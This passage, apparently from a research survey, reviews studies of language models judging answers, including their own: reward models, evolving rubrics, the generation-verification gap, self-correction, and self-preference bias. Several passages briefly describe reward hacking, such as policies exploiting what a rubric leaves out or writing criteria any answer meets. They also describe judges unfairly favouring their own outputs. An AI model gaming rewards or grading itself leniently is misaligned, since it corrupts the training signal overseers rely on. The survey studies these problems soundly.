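The team tested judging ability on RewardBench, which checks whether a judge picks the better of two answers, and varied the training data to see what that ability depended on.

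| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B base model) | 57.2 |
| Checkable problems and open instructions | 62.4 |
| Ranked answers only (a separate reward model) | 83.6 |
| Ranked answers and open instructions | 84.7 |
| Ranked answers and checkable problems | 85.2 |

Learning to solve checkable problems seems to make a model only slightly better at judging. Nearly all the improvement came from the ranked answers, which record the preferences of people and other models. Lu and colleagues conclude that self-generated rewards alone can't make a base model a reliable judge, and that human preferences seem essential at the start.

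For open-ended writing, the model trained on the full mixture scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, against 42.24 for a policy trained with the separate reward model. The base model scored 41.61, so neither method raised the score much. The paper's two headline figures also come from different models. The model that scored 85.2 as a judge was trained on no open instructions and scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval.

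A similar method has been used in training at a much larger scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says in its announcement of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, that the model acts as its own critic on tasks with no checkable answer. The critic first learns from preference data, then compares pairs of K2's answers using several rubrics, some general and some that annotators wrote for particular kinds of request. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, lists clarity, fluent conversation and objectivity among the general criteria. Other rules, such as a ban on opening with praise, are meant to block easy ways of winning the critic's comparisons.

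While K2 trains, its attempts at checkable tasks keep updating the critic. Staying accurate about mathematics and code is meant to make the critic a better judge of essays and to keep its standards rising as the policy improves. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the initial preference data may matter more. K2's benchmark scores can't settle the question, because they reflect every part of its training.

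### Rubrics that change during training

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) observes that most rubrics used in training come from stronger models or outside labels and then stay fixed. This becomes a problem as the policy improves, because a criterion that every answer in a group meets no longer separates good answers from bad, and the policy can exploit whatever the rubric leaves out.

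The strongest answer to this problem in late 2026 came from Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. Their judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, with no help from a stronger one. It compares the policy's answers in pairs on one criterion at a time, and an answer's score on that criterion is the share of the other answers it beats. Training starts with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. After the first stage, the reward is

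R = ½ × (win rate on the newest criterion) + ½ × (average win rate on the earlier ones)

Suppose a story beats six of the seven others on the newest criterion and an average of three on the earlier ones. Its reward is ½ × 6/7 + ½ × 3/7, or about 0.64. The extra weight on the newest criterion gives the policy a clear signal about what has changed, while the half of the reward based on earlier criteria discourages it from forgetting what it learned before.

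The team chose 100 steps after training separate models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. Each model's scores on its criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Training on a whole fixed rubric similarly raised the reward almost to its maximum without steadily improving the win rate against the starting model, and the stories became repetitive, with occasional words in other languages.

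The team tested comparisons and changing criteria separately on Qwen3-4B. FictionBench compares short stories, with GPT-5.2 as the grader.

| Method | FictionBench win rate against starting model | Improvement on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, answers scored singly | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, answers compared in pairs | 69.6% | – |
| Criteria added in stages, answers scored singly | 55.7% | 13.4% |
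| Criteria added in stages, answers compared in pairs | 73.9% | 14.6% |
| Rubrics written for each question | – | 13.5% |

Comparing answers in pairs accounted for most of the difference in fiction, while adding criteria in stages accounted for most of it in health. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to the kind of criterion involved. A judge can tell fairly reliably whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but has trouble giving a numerical score to the quality of a plot.

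This study also answers the objection that only models had graded the results. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. No stronger model wrote references or judged answers during training, so the improvement is hard to attribute to distillation. The result is probably the best evidence so far that a model can improve at open-ended writing by judging its own work, if someone tells it what to look for.

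People still had to supply that guidance. For the health experiments, the team drew up 13 general criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so both the physicians' judgement and the test itself helped to shape the training. The annotators compared the trained model only with the starting model, so the evidence for an advantage over a fixed rubric comes from automatic graders. The order of the criteria also mattered. Three random orders all did well on FictionBench, but their win rates on another writing benchmark ranged from 51% to 72%. The method also takes a lot of computation. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so a judge with 13 criteria needs at least 364 comparisons for each question.

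Models can write some of the criteria themselves. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) finds new criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers, and reports improvements of up to 8 points over human-written rubrics alone. *RARE* (2026) replaces only the criteria that no longer distinguish between answers.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model search for the facts a good answer would need before it writes a rubric, instead of relying on what it already knows. For a question about daily sugar intake, the model looks up the recommendations and which kinds of sugar they cover, then turns its findings into criteria. In one version, the policy trains on rubrics it wrote itself and then writes the rubrics for the next round. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Xiaohongshu and Fudan University Use DR-Rubric to Build Scoring Criteria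 for Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports average scores of 60.8, 60.2 and 61.2 on six benchmarks after the first three rounds. These scores are competitive with those from rubrics written by GPT-5 and Gemini, but they barely improved over the three rounds. With further rounds, the reward could keep rising while actual performance collapsed.

A model that writes its own rubric can easily raise its reward by writing criteria that any answer would meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), which has the model write a rubric before it answers, acknowledges this risk. To reduce it, the method also scores each answer against an outside rubric, on the assumption that the model will then learn to write criteria closer to the outside ones.

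## Can a model grade an answer it could not produce?

Self-judgement matters most on questions that a model sometimes gets wrong, because there is nothing to correct if every answer is right. But a model that often gets a question wrong may also misjudge answers to it. Depending on the task, the model may repeat its mistakes when it judges, as supporters of reference answers expect, or catch them, as supporters of self-judgement expect. The latter argue that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

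### What checking adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the generation-verification gap a formal definition. A model writes many answers to each question, a judge scores them, and a weighting favours those with high scores. The gap is the resulting improvement in average quality:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers and g is the judge. In self-evaluation, they are the same model. The judge's score is û_g, and w turns it into a weight, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. J is the average quality of the answers, so J(f[w(û_g)]) is their average quality after weighting. When each answer is either right or wrong, the gap is the accuracy of the answers that pass minus the accuracy of all the answers.

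In the bat-and-ball example, three of the eight answers are right, so the accuracy before checking is 37.5%.

| What the judge passes | Accuracy of the passed answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The three right answers | 100% | +62.5 points |
| The three right answers and one wrong one | 75% | +37.5 points |
| All eight | 37.5% | 0 |
| Right answers 37.5% of the time, wrong ones 62.5% | about 26% | about −11 points |

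The last row shows the judge that solves the puzzle again the same way the policy did. Selecting answers with its verdicts is worse than selecting without checking.

A model that is already 99% accurate can gain only one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room left for improvement. On maths problems, this relative gap grew with the computing power used to train the model, at least with the more reliable checking methods. The smallest models had no gap with most checking methods, even though they solved some of the problems.

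In theory, the gap should be large for puzzles and integrals and small for recalling facts. Song and colleagues tested both ends of this range. For facts they used Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, and for puzzles they used 288 small sudokus on a 4-by-4 grid. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen2:

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
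| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

The trivia results fit the theory. The largest model answered three times as many questions correctly as the smallest in the table, but was no better at identifying which of its own answers were right. The sudoku results fit only for the largest model, whose accuracy nearly tripled when it kept only the solutions it had approved. Checking a sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers, but the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy did not improve when it checked its solutions. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data includes many examples of checking maths but not of checking sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but the results do show that a model can fail at a check that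 is easy in principle.

They also paired different models as writer and judge. A stronger judge increased the gap, while a stronger writer reduced it, presumably because the writer's remaining mistakes were harder to spot. The second effect is a problem for any plan to have a fixed judge supervise an improving policy.

### Facts a model half knows

Later work complicates the finding about facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to produce the facts and to say whether proposed answers were correct. The models learned to recognize a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognize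 them declined more slowly.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when Davidson and colleagues asked about share-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When the training data covered a fact very little, a model could neither produce nor recognize the answer. With somewhat more coverage, it could only recognize the answer, and with a lot, it could do both. A model can therefore recognize some facts it can't produce, but mainly those it has only partly learned.

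This helps a self-judge less than it seems to. The wrong answers in these tests were plausible alternatives chosen by the researchers, while a self-judge must grade the wrong answers that the model itself was most likely to produce. If a mistaken belief led the model to give a wrong date, the same belief will often lead it to approve that date. Song and colleagues tested models on their own answers and found almost no gap. Their test is closer to the situation in self-training, although their models were older.

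Davidson and colleagues also replaced some of the invented facts with new versions and trained the models on those. The models then produced only the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. A judge with this flaw would pass outdated answers that the policy no longer gives.

### Grading questions the judge got wrong

Recall and puzzles are extreme cases. Many useful questions need both knowledge and several steps of reasoning, and have no quick check. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 such questions. The team took 40 from the maths and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, an existing set of conversations, and worked with experts to write another 160 on business and finance. Six models answered every question, which gave 1,200 answers. Three analysts labelled each answer as right or wrong, and the team discarded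 the 13% without a clear verdict.

Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test, each judge saw a right answer and a wrong one and had to pick the right one. The team separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong, and measured agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong, human reference |
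|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge did much worse at grading answers to questions it had got wrong itself, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on them. These questions are harder, but that alone does not explain the drop. With a human-written reference, the judges could tell the answers to the same questions apart, and most or all of the lost agreement returned.

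High average agreement with people can hide this weakness. If a judge can answer 90% of the questions in a benchmark, its grading failures on the other 10% barely affect the average, but those may be the questions where the policy most needs correction.

Krumdick and colleagues also found that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge with poor ones. Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references agreed with the analysts more closely than GPT-4o did with model-written references. The study probably overstates the benefit of human-written references, because the analysts had the same solutions when they labelled the answers. Any quirk in a solution would have influenced the labels and the judge in the same direction. Still, this is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.30 to 0.83, because the questions had definite answers and at least two people had checked each solution.

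### The judge's own answer as a reference

When no outside reference exists, the judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 judges and 21 tasks. The judges marked answers from three weaker models as correct or incorrect.

They first measured how closely answering and judging go together without this step. For each question, they recorded whether the judge answered it correctly (G), whether its verdict was correct (J), and whether the answer it was judging was correct (A). The last of these matters because most judges say "correct" too often, so they look accurate whenever the answer happens to be right. To remove its influence, the team calculated a partial correlation:

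r(G,J | A) = (r_GJ − r_GA · r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

Each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the three records. The main results cover 11 judges on three datasets. Of the 33 partial correlations, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that judging ability is largely independent of answering ability.

This seems to contradict *No Free Labels*, but a low correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes can still reflect a large difference in accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, the multi-subject test, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was 0.28. If a judge answers 70% of questions correctly and gives the right verdict on 80% of answers, an ordinary correlation of that size would mean that its verdicts were about 24 points more accurate on the questions it could answer. The tests also differ in design, because each pair in *No Free Labels* contained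 one right answer and one wrong one, so a tendency to say "correct" couldn't help the judge.

Lin and colleagues show that a judge can answer a question correctly but fail to use that answer when grading. On MMLU-Pro, even large judges such as Llama 3.1 405B were only around 60% accurate when grading wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. Putting the judge's own answer in the prompt made it use that answer. The average correlation rose by about 0.35, and 22 of the 33 correlations were above 0.5.

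A closer link between answering and judging is an advantage only if the judge answers well. On MMLU-Pro, the judge's own answer improved its verdicts only if the judge got more than half the questions right. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets, but some simple arithmetic shows why there should be one. Suppose the judge accepts an answer only when it matches its own. Let a be the chance that the judge's answer is right, and s the chance that, when the judge is wrong, it has made the same mistake as the answer it is judging. Then

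share of right answers accepted = a

share of wrong answers rejected = 1 − (1 − a)s

If s is 0.2, the results are as follows:

| Judge's own accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 20% | 84% |

A weak judge that relies on its own answer rejects nearly everything, including most of the right answers. An ordinary judge accepts too many answers, and making it rely on its own answer helps only when a is high enough.

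Training can still work with such errors as long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones, which happens when a is greater than (1 − a)s. If the model solves the bat-and-ball puzzle three times in eight and its mistakes are scattered, with s at 0.2, right answers pass 37.5% of the time and wrong ones 12.5%, so the update favors right answers. If every wrong answer is 10 cents, s is 1 and the update favors the wrong answer, as it does with a majority vote.

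In *No Free Labels*, four of the five judges agreed less with the analysts when they used their own answer as the reference on questions they had got wrong, and the fifth showed no change. On questions they had got right, all five agreed more, with GPT-4o rising from 0.78 to 0.86. The method can therefore look like a clear improvement on a benchmark average while making the judge worse on the questions it can't solve.

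### Revising without knowing what is wrong

A critique requires more of the judge than a verdict does, because the judge has to find the fault. Researchers often test this by asking a model to revise its own answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) as finding that models often failed to improve consistently when they revised their answers to reasoning problems without good outside feedback.

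The 2023 models lacked the long reasoning training that later ones received, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test on 34 newer models. They collected 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer met them. The models wrote an answer and could revise it up to four times. In one version, they received no feedback and could choose when to stop. In the other, they were told after each attempt which criteria they had failed. The table shows the percentage of problems on which the answer met every criterion.

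| Model | First answer | Last answer, no feedback | Last answer, with the failed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without feedback, the scores of reasoning models from commercial labs changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points, slightly better than most models without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 did most of its checking while writing its first answer. In later rounds it wrote about 70% less reasoning and mainly confirmed the answer it already had. Despite the general failure, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 corrected some of its answers on AIME 2024, the competition maths test.

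The difference between the last two columns overstates how bad these models are at finding their own mistakes. The checklists decide the score, and the team derived most of them from reference answers, so the feedback may give away part of the solution. A model without feedback also has no way to identify a particular point that the grader requires in an essay.

In a further experiment that helps separate these problems, Lee and colleagues showed two models the whole checklist without saying which criteria they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%. Its results with and without feedback had differed by 63.4 points, of which seeing the criteria accounted for 44.5 and knowing which ones it had failed accounted for the other 18.9. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 4.6% to 48.2%. Both models could find many of their own failures once they knew the criteria, which supports giving a self-judge a rubric.

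The newest models in this test date from 2025, and later models may revise better. Training can also change the result. DeepSeekMath-V2 improved its proofs by criticising and rewriting them without a reference solution, but only after it had learned from experts' scores to recognise flawed proofs.

### Judging research proposals

Some judgements have neither a short answer nor an agreed checklist. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. This matters to AI companies that want to automate such research, since a poor choice of project can waste months of work.

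The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Even experts found the scoring hard. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Among the revised preferences they were strongly confident in, agreement was 68%.

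For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about. They used that researcher's preference as the label. To estimate human performance, they compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and found 77% agreement.

The models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. Even the top score is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, a judge that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials. The team tested 19 models, and the best of 19 independent guessers would probably score close to 60%. One sign that Fable 5 did more than guess is that its accuracy rose when it had more room to reason, from 48% to 60% in this test and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time. No other model improved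 with more reasoning in both tests, and all the others scored within the range expected from guessing.

Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others, and the models often derived crude rules from them about, for example, which techniques a particular researcher liked.

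The labels are also a limited standard. A commenter on LessWrong's page for *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The published timings support the ten-minute figure. More time might change both the labels and the models' scores, and nobody yet knows which of the proposed projects would have succeeded.

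*TASTE* is a counterexample to the common assumption that good work is easier to recognize than to produce. Opus 4.6 could write the proposals, but neither it nor most of the other models could reliably tell which ones experts would prefer. Davidson and colleagues call this assumed difference between recognizing and producing the aesthetic form of the gap, and give the example of someone who admires Shakespeare but couldn't write like him.

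### Where a reference is unnecessary

On this evidence, a model can grade an answer without a reference when it can carry out a routine check. Fairly small models can do this for Countdown puzzles and simple integrals, while sudoku required a much larger one. A model can also grade answers to questions it usually solves, especially if it commits to its own answer first. Models can solve more questions as they improve. GPT-4o answered 68% of Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions correctly, and a current model would presumably need a reference for fewer of them.

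Grading without a reference is risky when the model is usually wrong and checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Examples include facts the model has learned badly, where searching would help more than further thought, and hard problems in specialist fields. The difficulty persists as models improve, because training moves on to harder questions as the easy ones stop providing a signal.

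A model's ability to grade open-ended work depends on whether someone can state the standard. Grading is fairly reliable for general chat, where strong judges agree with people on most pairs of answers without a reference. Stories and essays can be graded against good criteria, as Motwani and colleagues' annotators and *RefineBench* both suggest. Research proposals are harder to grade. Most models in *TASTE* did no better than chance, even when given the researchers' own rubric.

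## Does a model favour its own answers?

A judge may score its own answers higher than other models' answers of the same quality, which is called self-preference. It may also miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. These two problems often occur together, but they matter in different situations.

If a judge adds one point to the score of every answer it wrote, that point can decide which model comes out ahead in a comparison with other models, so self-preference is a serious problem for benchmarks. In self-training, however, the model wrote every candidate, so every score rises by one point. The group mean rises by the same amount, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, and DPO gets the same winners and losers. Yes-or-no verdicts are a partial exception, because a more lenient judge passes more wrong answers.

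Errors shared by the policy and the judge do more harm in self-training. If both get 10 cents as the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem, the judge gives extra credit only to that wrong answer, and training reinforces it.

### Bias or better answers?

The best-known early evidence comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). According to the summary in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), they found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own text to some extent, and that models that were better at this favoured their own text more strongly.

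A model can prefer its own answers without being biased, since the better of two models should usually do so. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compared each judge's verdicts with the combined verdict of three outside models. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, while the outside models preferred them 54.5% of the time, so it slightly underrated its own answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B preferred its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the outside models did, and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1 points more often. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased.

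But a weak judge can get a high score on this measure without favouring itself. If it can't tell which of two answers is better, it will choose its own about half the time, even when its own is nearly always worse.

### Comparing equally wrong answers

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates guessing from self-preference. In its tests, a judge compares its own answer with an opponent's, and an answer key or a panel of other models determines which is better. The paper measures self-preference as the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer, and calls it legitimate when that answer is better and illegitimate when it is worse.

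The overall bias depends on both:

bias = (1 − A) × I − A × (1 − L)

Here A is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, I is illegitimate self-preference and L is legitimate self-preference. If A is 60%, I is 40% and L is 80%, the bias is 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The judge's undeserved votes for itself nearly cancel out the votes it should have given itself but didn't, so a small overall bias can hide many wrong judgements. Roytburg and colleagues focus on I for this reason.

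Their control keeps the question and the opponent's answer but replaces the judge's own answer with one from another model that was also wrong, or also worse than the opponent's. If the judge votes for this answer just as often, its original votes had nothing to do with who wrote the answer. The remaining self-preference is

probability of voting for its own worse answer − probability of voting for the other model's worse answer

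For example, Llama 3.3 70B judged 58 of its wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects. It gave them an average probability of 65.4% when the alternative was right. The published difference is 23.3 points, so it gave other models' wrong answers an average of 42.1%. The control therefore accounts for 42.1/65.4, or about 64%, of the apparent self-preference. The table shows this result with four others.

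| Judge and test | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |

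Roytburg and colleagues reused Chen and colleagues' AlpacaEval data, and on that data the control reverses the trend with size. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, shows no self-preference and was evidently guessing, while the 32-billion-parameter model shows a clear amount. On MMLU, the remaining bias of the Qwen2.5 models also rises steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion.

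Across 37,448 comparisons, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. This average includes reductions of more than 100%, from judges that preferred other models' worse answers to their own. Capping those reductions at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. About half of the results remained statistically significant, so some models do favour their own answers.

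The remaining bias could arise because a judge still rates its wrong answer to a multiple-choice question as correct, and so prefers it to a different wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. But the results were similar, though noisier, when the team used only answers that made the same mistake as the judge. Style may explain part of this bias. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite all the answers in one style, Llama 3.1 8B's bias on their measure fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

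The control is weaker on open-ended tasks, where two answers can both be worse than the opponent's without being equally good. The GPT-4 result comes from a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, and newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, wrote the replacement summaries. GPT-4 may have preferred these summaries because they were better than its own.

### Newer judges

Most of the models in that study date from 2024. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing reference answers or the names of the models that wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, with or without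 a rubric.

A more plausible explanation for this result than guessing is that a model writes and judges by the same standards. If completeness is one of those standards, for example, the model will write thorough answers and rank thorough answers highly. Guessing doesn't easily explain the result because random errors would move a weak model's answers up towards the middle of the ranking but a strong model's answers down.

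Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found more mixed results among 20 models. They used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer in pairs by other models. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured other models, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time, against 42.2%. The baseline averages over many writers, so a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself.

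### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having models choose story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients, then scored the selections from 1 to 7. When the judges weren't shown which model had made each selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. The difference disappeared once the team adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

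The team then took selections that each judge had scored about equally and added a label saying who had made them. Half of the labels were false.

| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Whether a selection was labelled as the judge's own changed its score by about 0.43 points, while its real author made almost no difference. Six judges raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for those labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the rest. In a repeat of the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility.

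Ansari and colleagues found that showing the models' names slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 places. A possible reason for the difference is that a name also carries a reputation, and a judge may not recognise the name as its own, whereas the words "your own" are explicit.

If every answer in self-training is labelled as the model's own, the label's effect should mostly cancel out, but it could still make a yes-or-no judge too lenient. Shao and colleagues' model was similarly lenient towards proofs it had just written. Hiding the authorship is an easy precaution.

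Other remedies have had less success. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reminded Llama 3.1 8B about self-preference before it compared news summaries, but this corrected none of its biased votes. Three of the four edits they made to the model's internal activations corrected 97% of the biased votes, but overturned 47% to 93% of its justified votes for itself. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step had inconsistent effects and increased the bias of some Qwen models.

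### Self-preference with a rubric

A rubric might leave less room for bias by asking about one specific point at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check. For coding problems, each criterion was a unit test, and the judge had to say whether the code would pass. They measured the ratio

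how often the judge passes its own failures / how often it passes unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's was 20.15, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78, and Qwen3 235B's was 0.83. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, so its high ratio compares small error rates. GPT-5's failures may also have been harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code that was about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio remained between about 7 and 15. The ratio of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explained much more of that model's ratio. This control is less exact than Roytburg and colleagues', which compares wrong answers to the same question.

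On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, each judge was compared with a majority vote of five models. After adjusting for each judge's usual leniency, Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points too high out of 100, and GPT-5 scored itself over 4 points too high. Two Llama judges were less lenient towards their own failures than towards other models' failures. Judges favoured their own answers more on criteria about communication or emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

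On a test of simple instructions such as "use no commas", models favoured their own answers much more when they compared answers in pairs than when they used a rubric. This is a reason not to rank a model against its rivals using its own pairwise judgements. The bias is less of a concern for methods such as Motwani and colleagues', where the policy wrote both answers in every pair. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

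### Accepting one's own mistakes

For self-training, it is more useful to know whether a judge is especially likely to pass its own wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this on medical questions about images. Six models each judged all the wrong answers the six had produced. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, all six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models'.

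*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that the more a judge's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from having a model from another family check it.

Neither result shows that the judge recognises its own writing. A model that misreads a scan will probably misread it again when checking its answer, and hiding the author's name can't prevent that.

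### Do references reduce the bias?

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote captions for 4,500 images, then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written reference captions in view and once without. Every model favoured its own captions in both settings, so the references did not remove the bias. The paper's measure of self-preference can't show how much the references reduced the bias, because it rescales the scores within each setting.

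Captions are hard to judge against a reference because many different captions can suit the same image. A reference should help more when it settles which answer is right, as it did in *No Free Labels* on questions the judges had answered wrongly themselves. Illegitimate self-preference in factual tests also occurs on questions the judge gets wrong, so references probably reduce it there. Repeating Roytburg and colleagues' control with a reference in the judge's prompt would test this directly.

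Even a definite reference may not help if an answer is hard to compare with it. A unit test specifies what a program should do, but the judge models in Pombal and colleagues' study still had to predict what the code would do, and they could repeat the mistake that had caused the bug.

### Judging one generator by another

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that the problem is built into scoring without references. A reference-free metric M gives a score to an answer y using only the input x. A model that generates text does much the same when it ranks possible outputs for an input. The metric therefore has its own best answer to every input:

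g(x) = the answer y with the highest M(x, y)

A reference-free metric in effect generates its own answer, g(x), to an input x and scores another system by comparing that system's answer with g(x). It will favour systems that resemble it and may penalise a system that does better. A reference-based metric also uses a reference answer, which the system being scored doesn't have.

They tested this on two metrics for translation and one for summaries. For each metric, they searched for outputs that it scored highly and used them in place of human references. The similarity of a system's outputs to these replacements correlated strongly with the system's original score, at 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88 on average. The high-scoring outputs could be badly wrong. One German sentence says that a man has quite a hangover (*Kater*, which also means "cat"). The metric Prism-src scored a translation in which he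 has a powerful cat higher than the correct human one.

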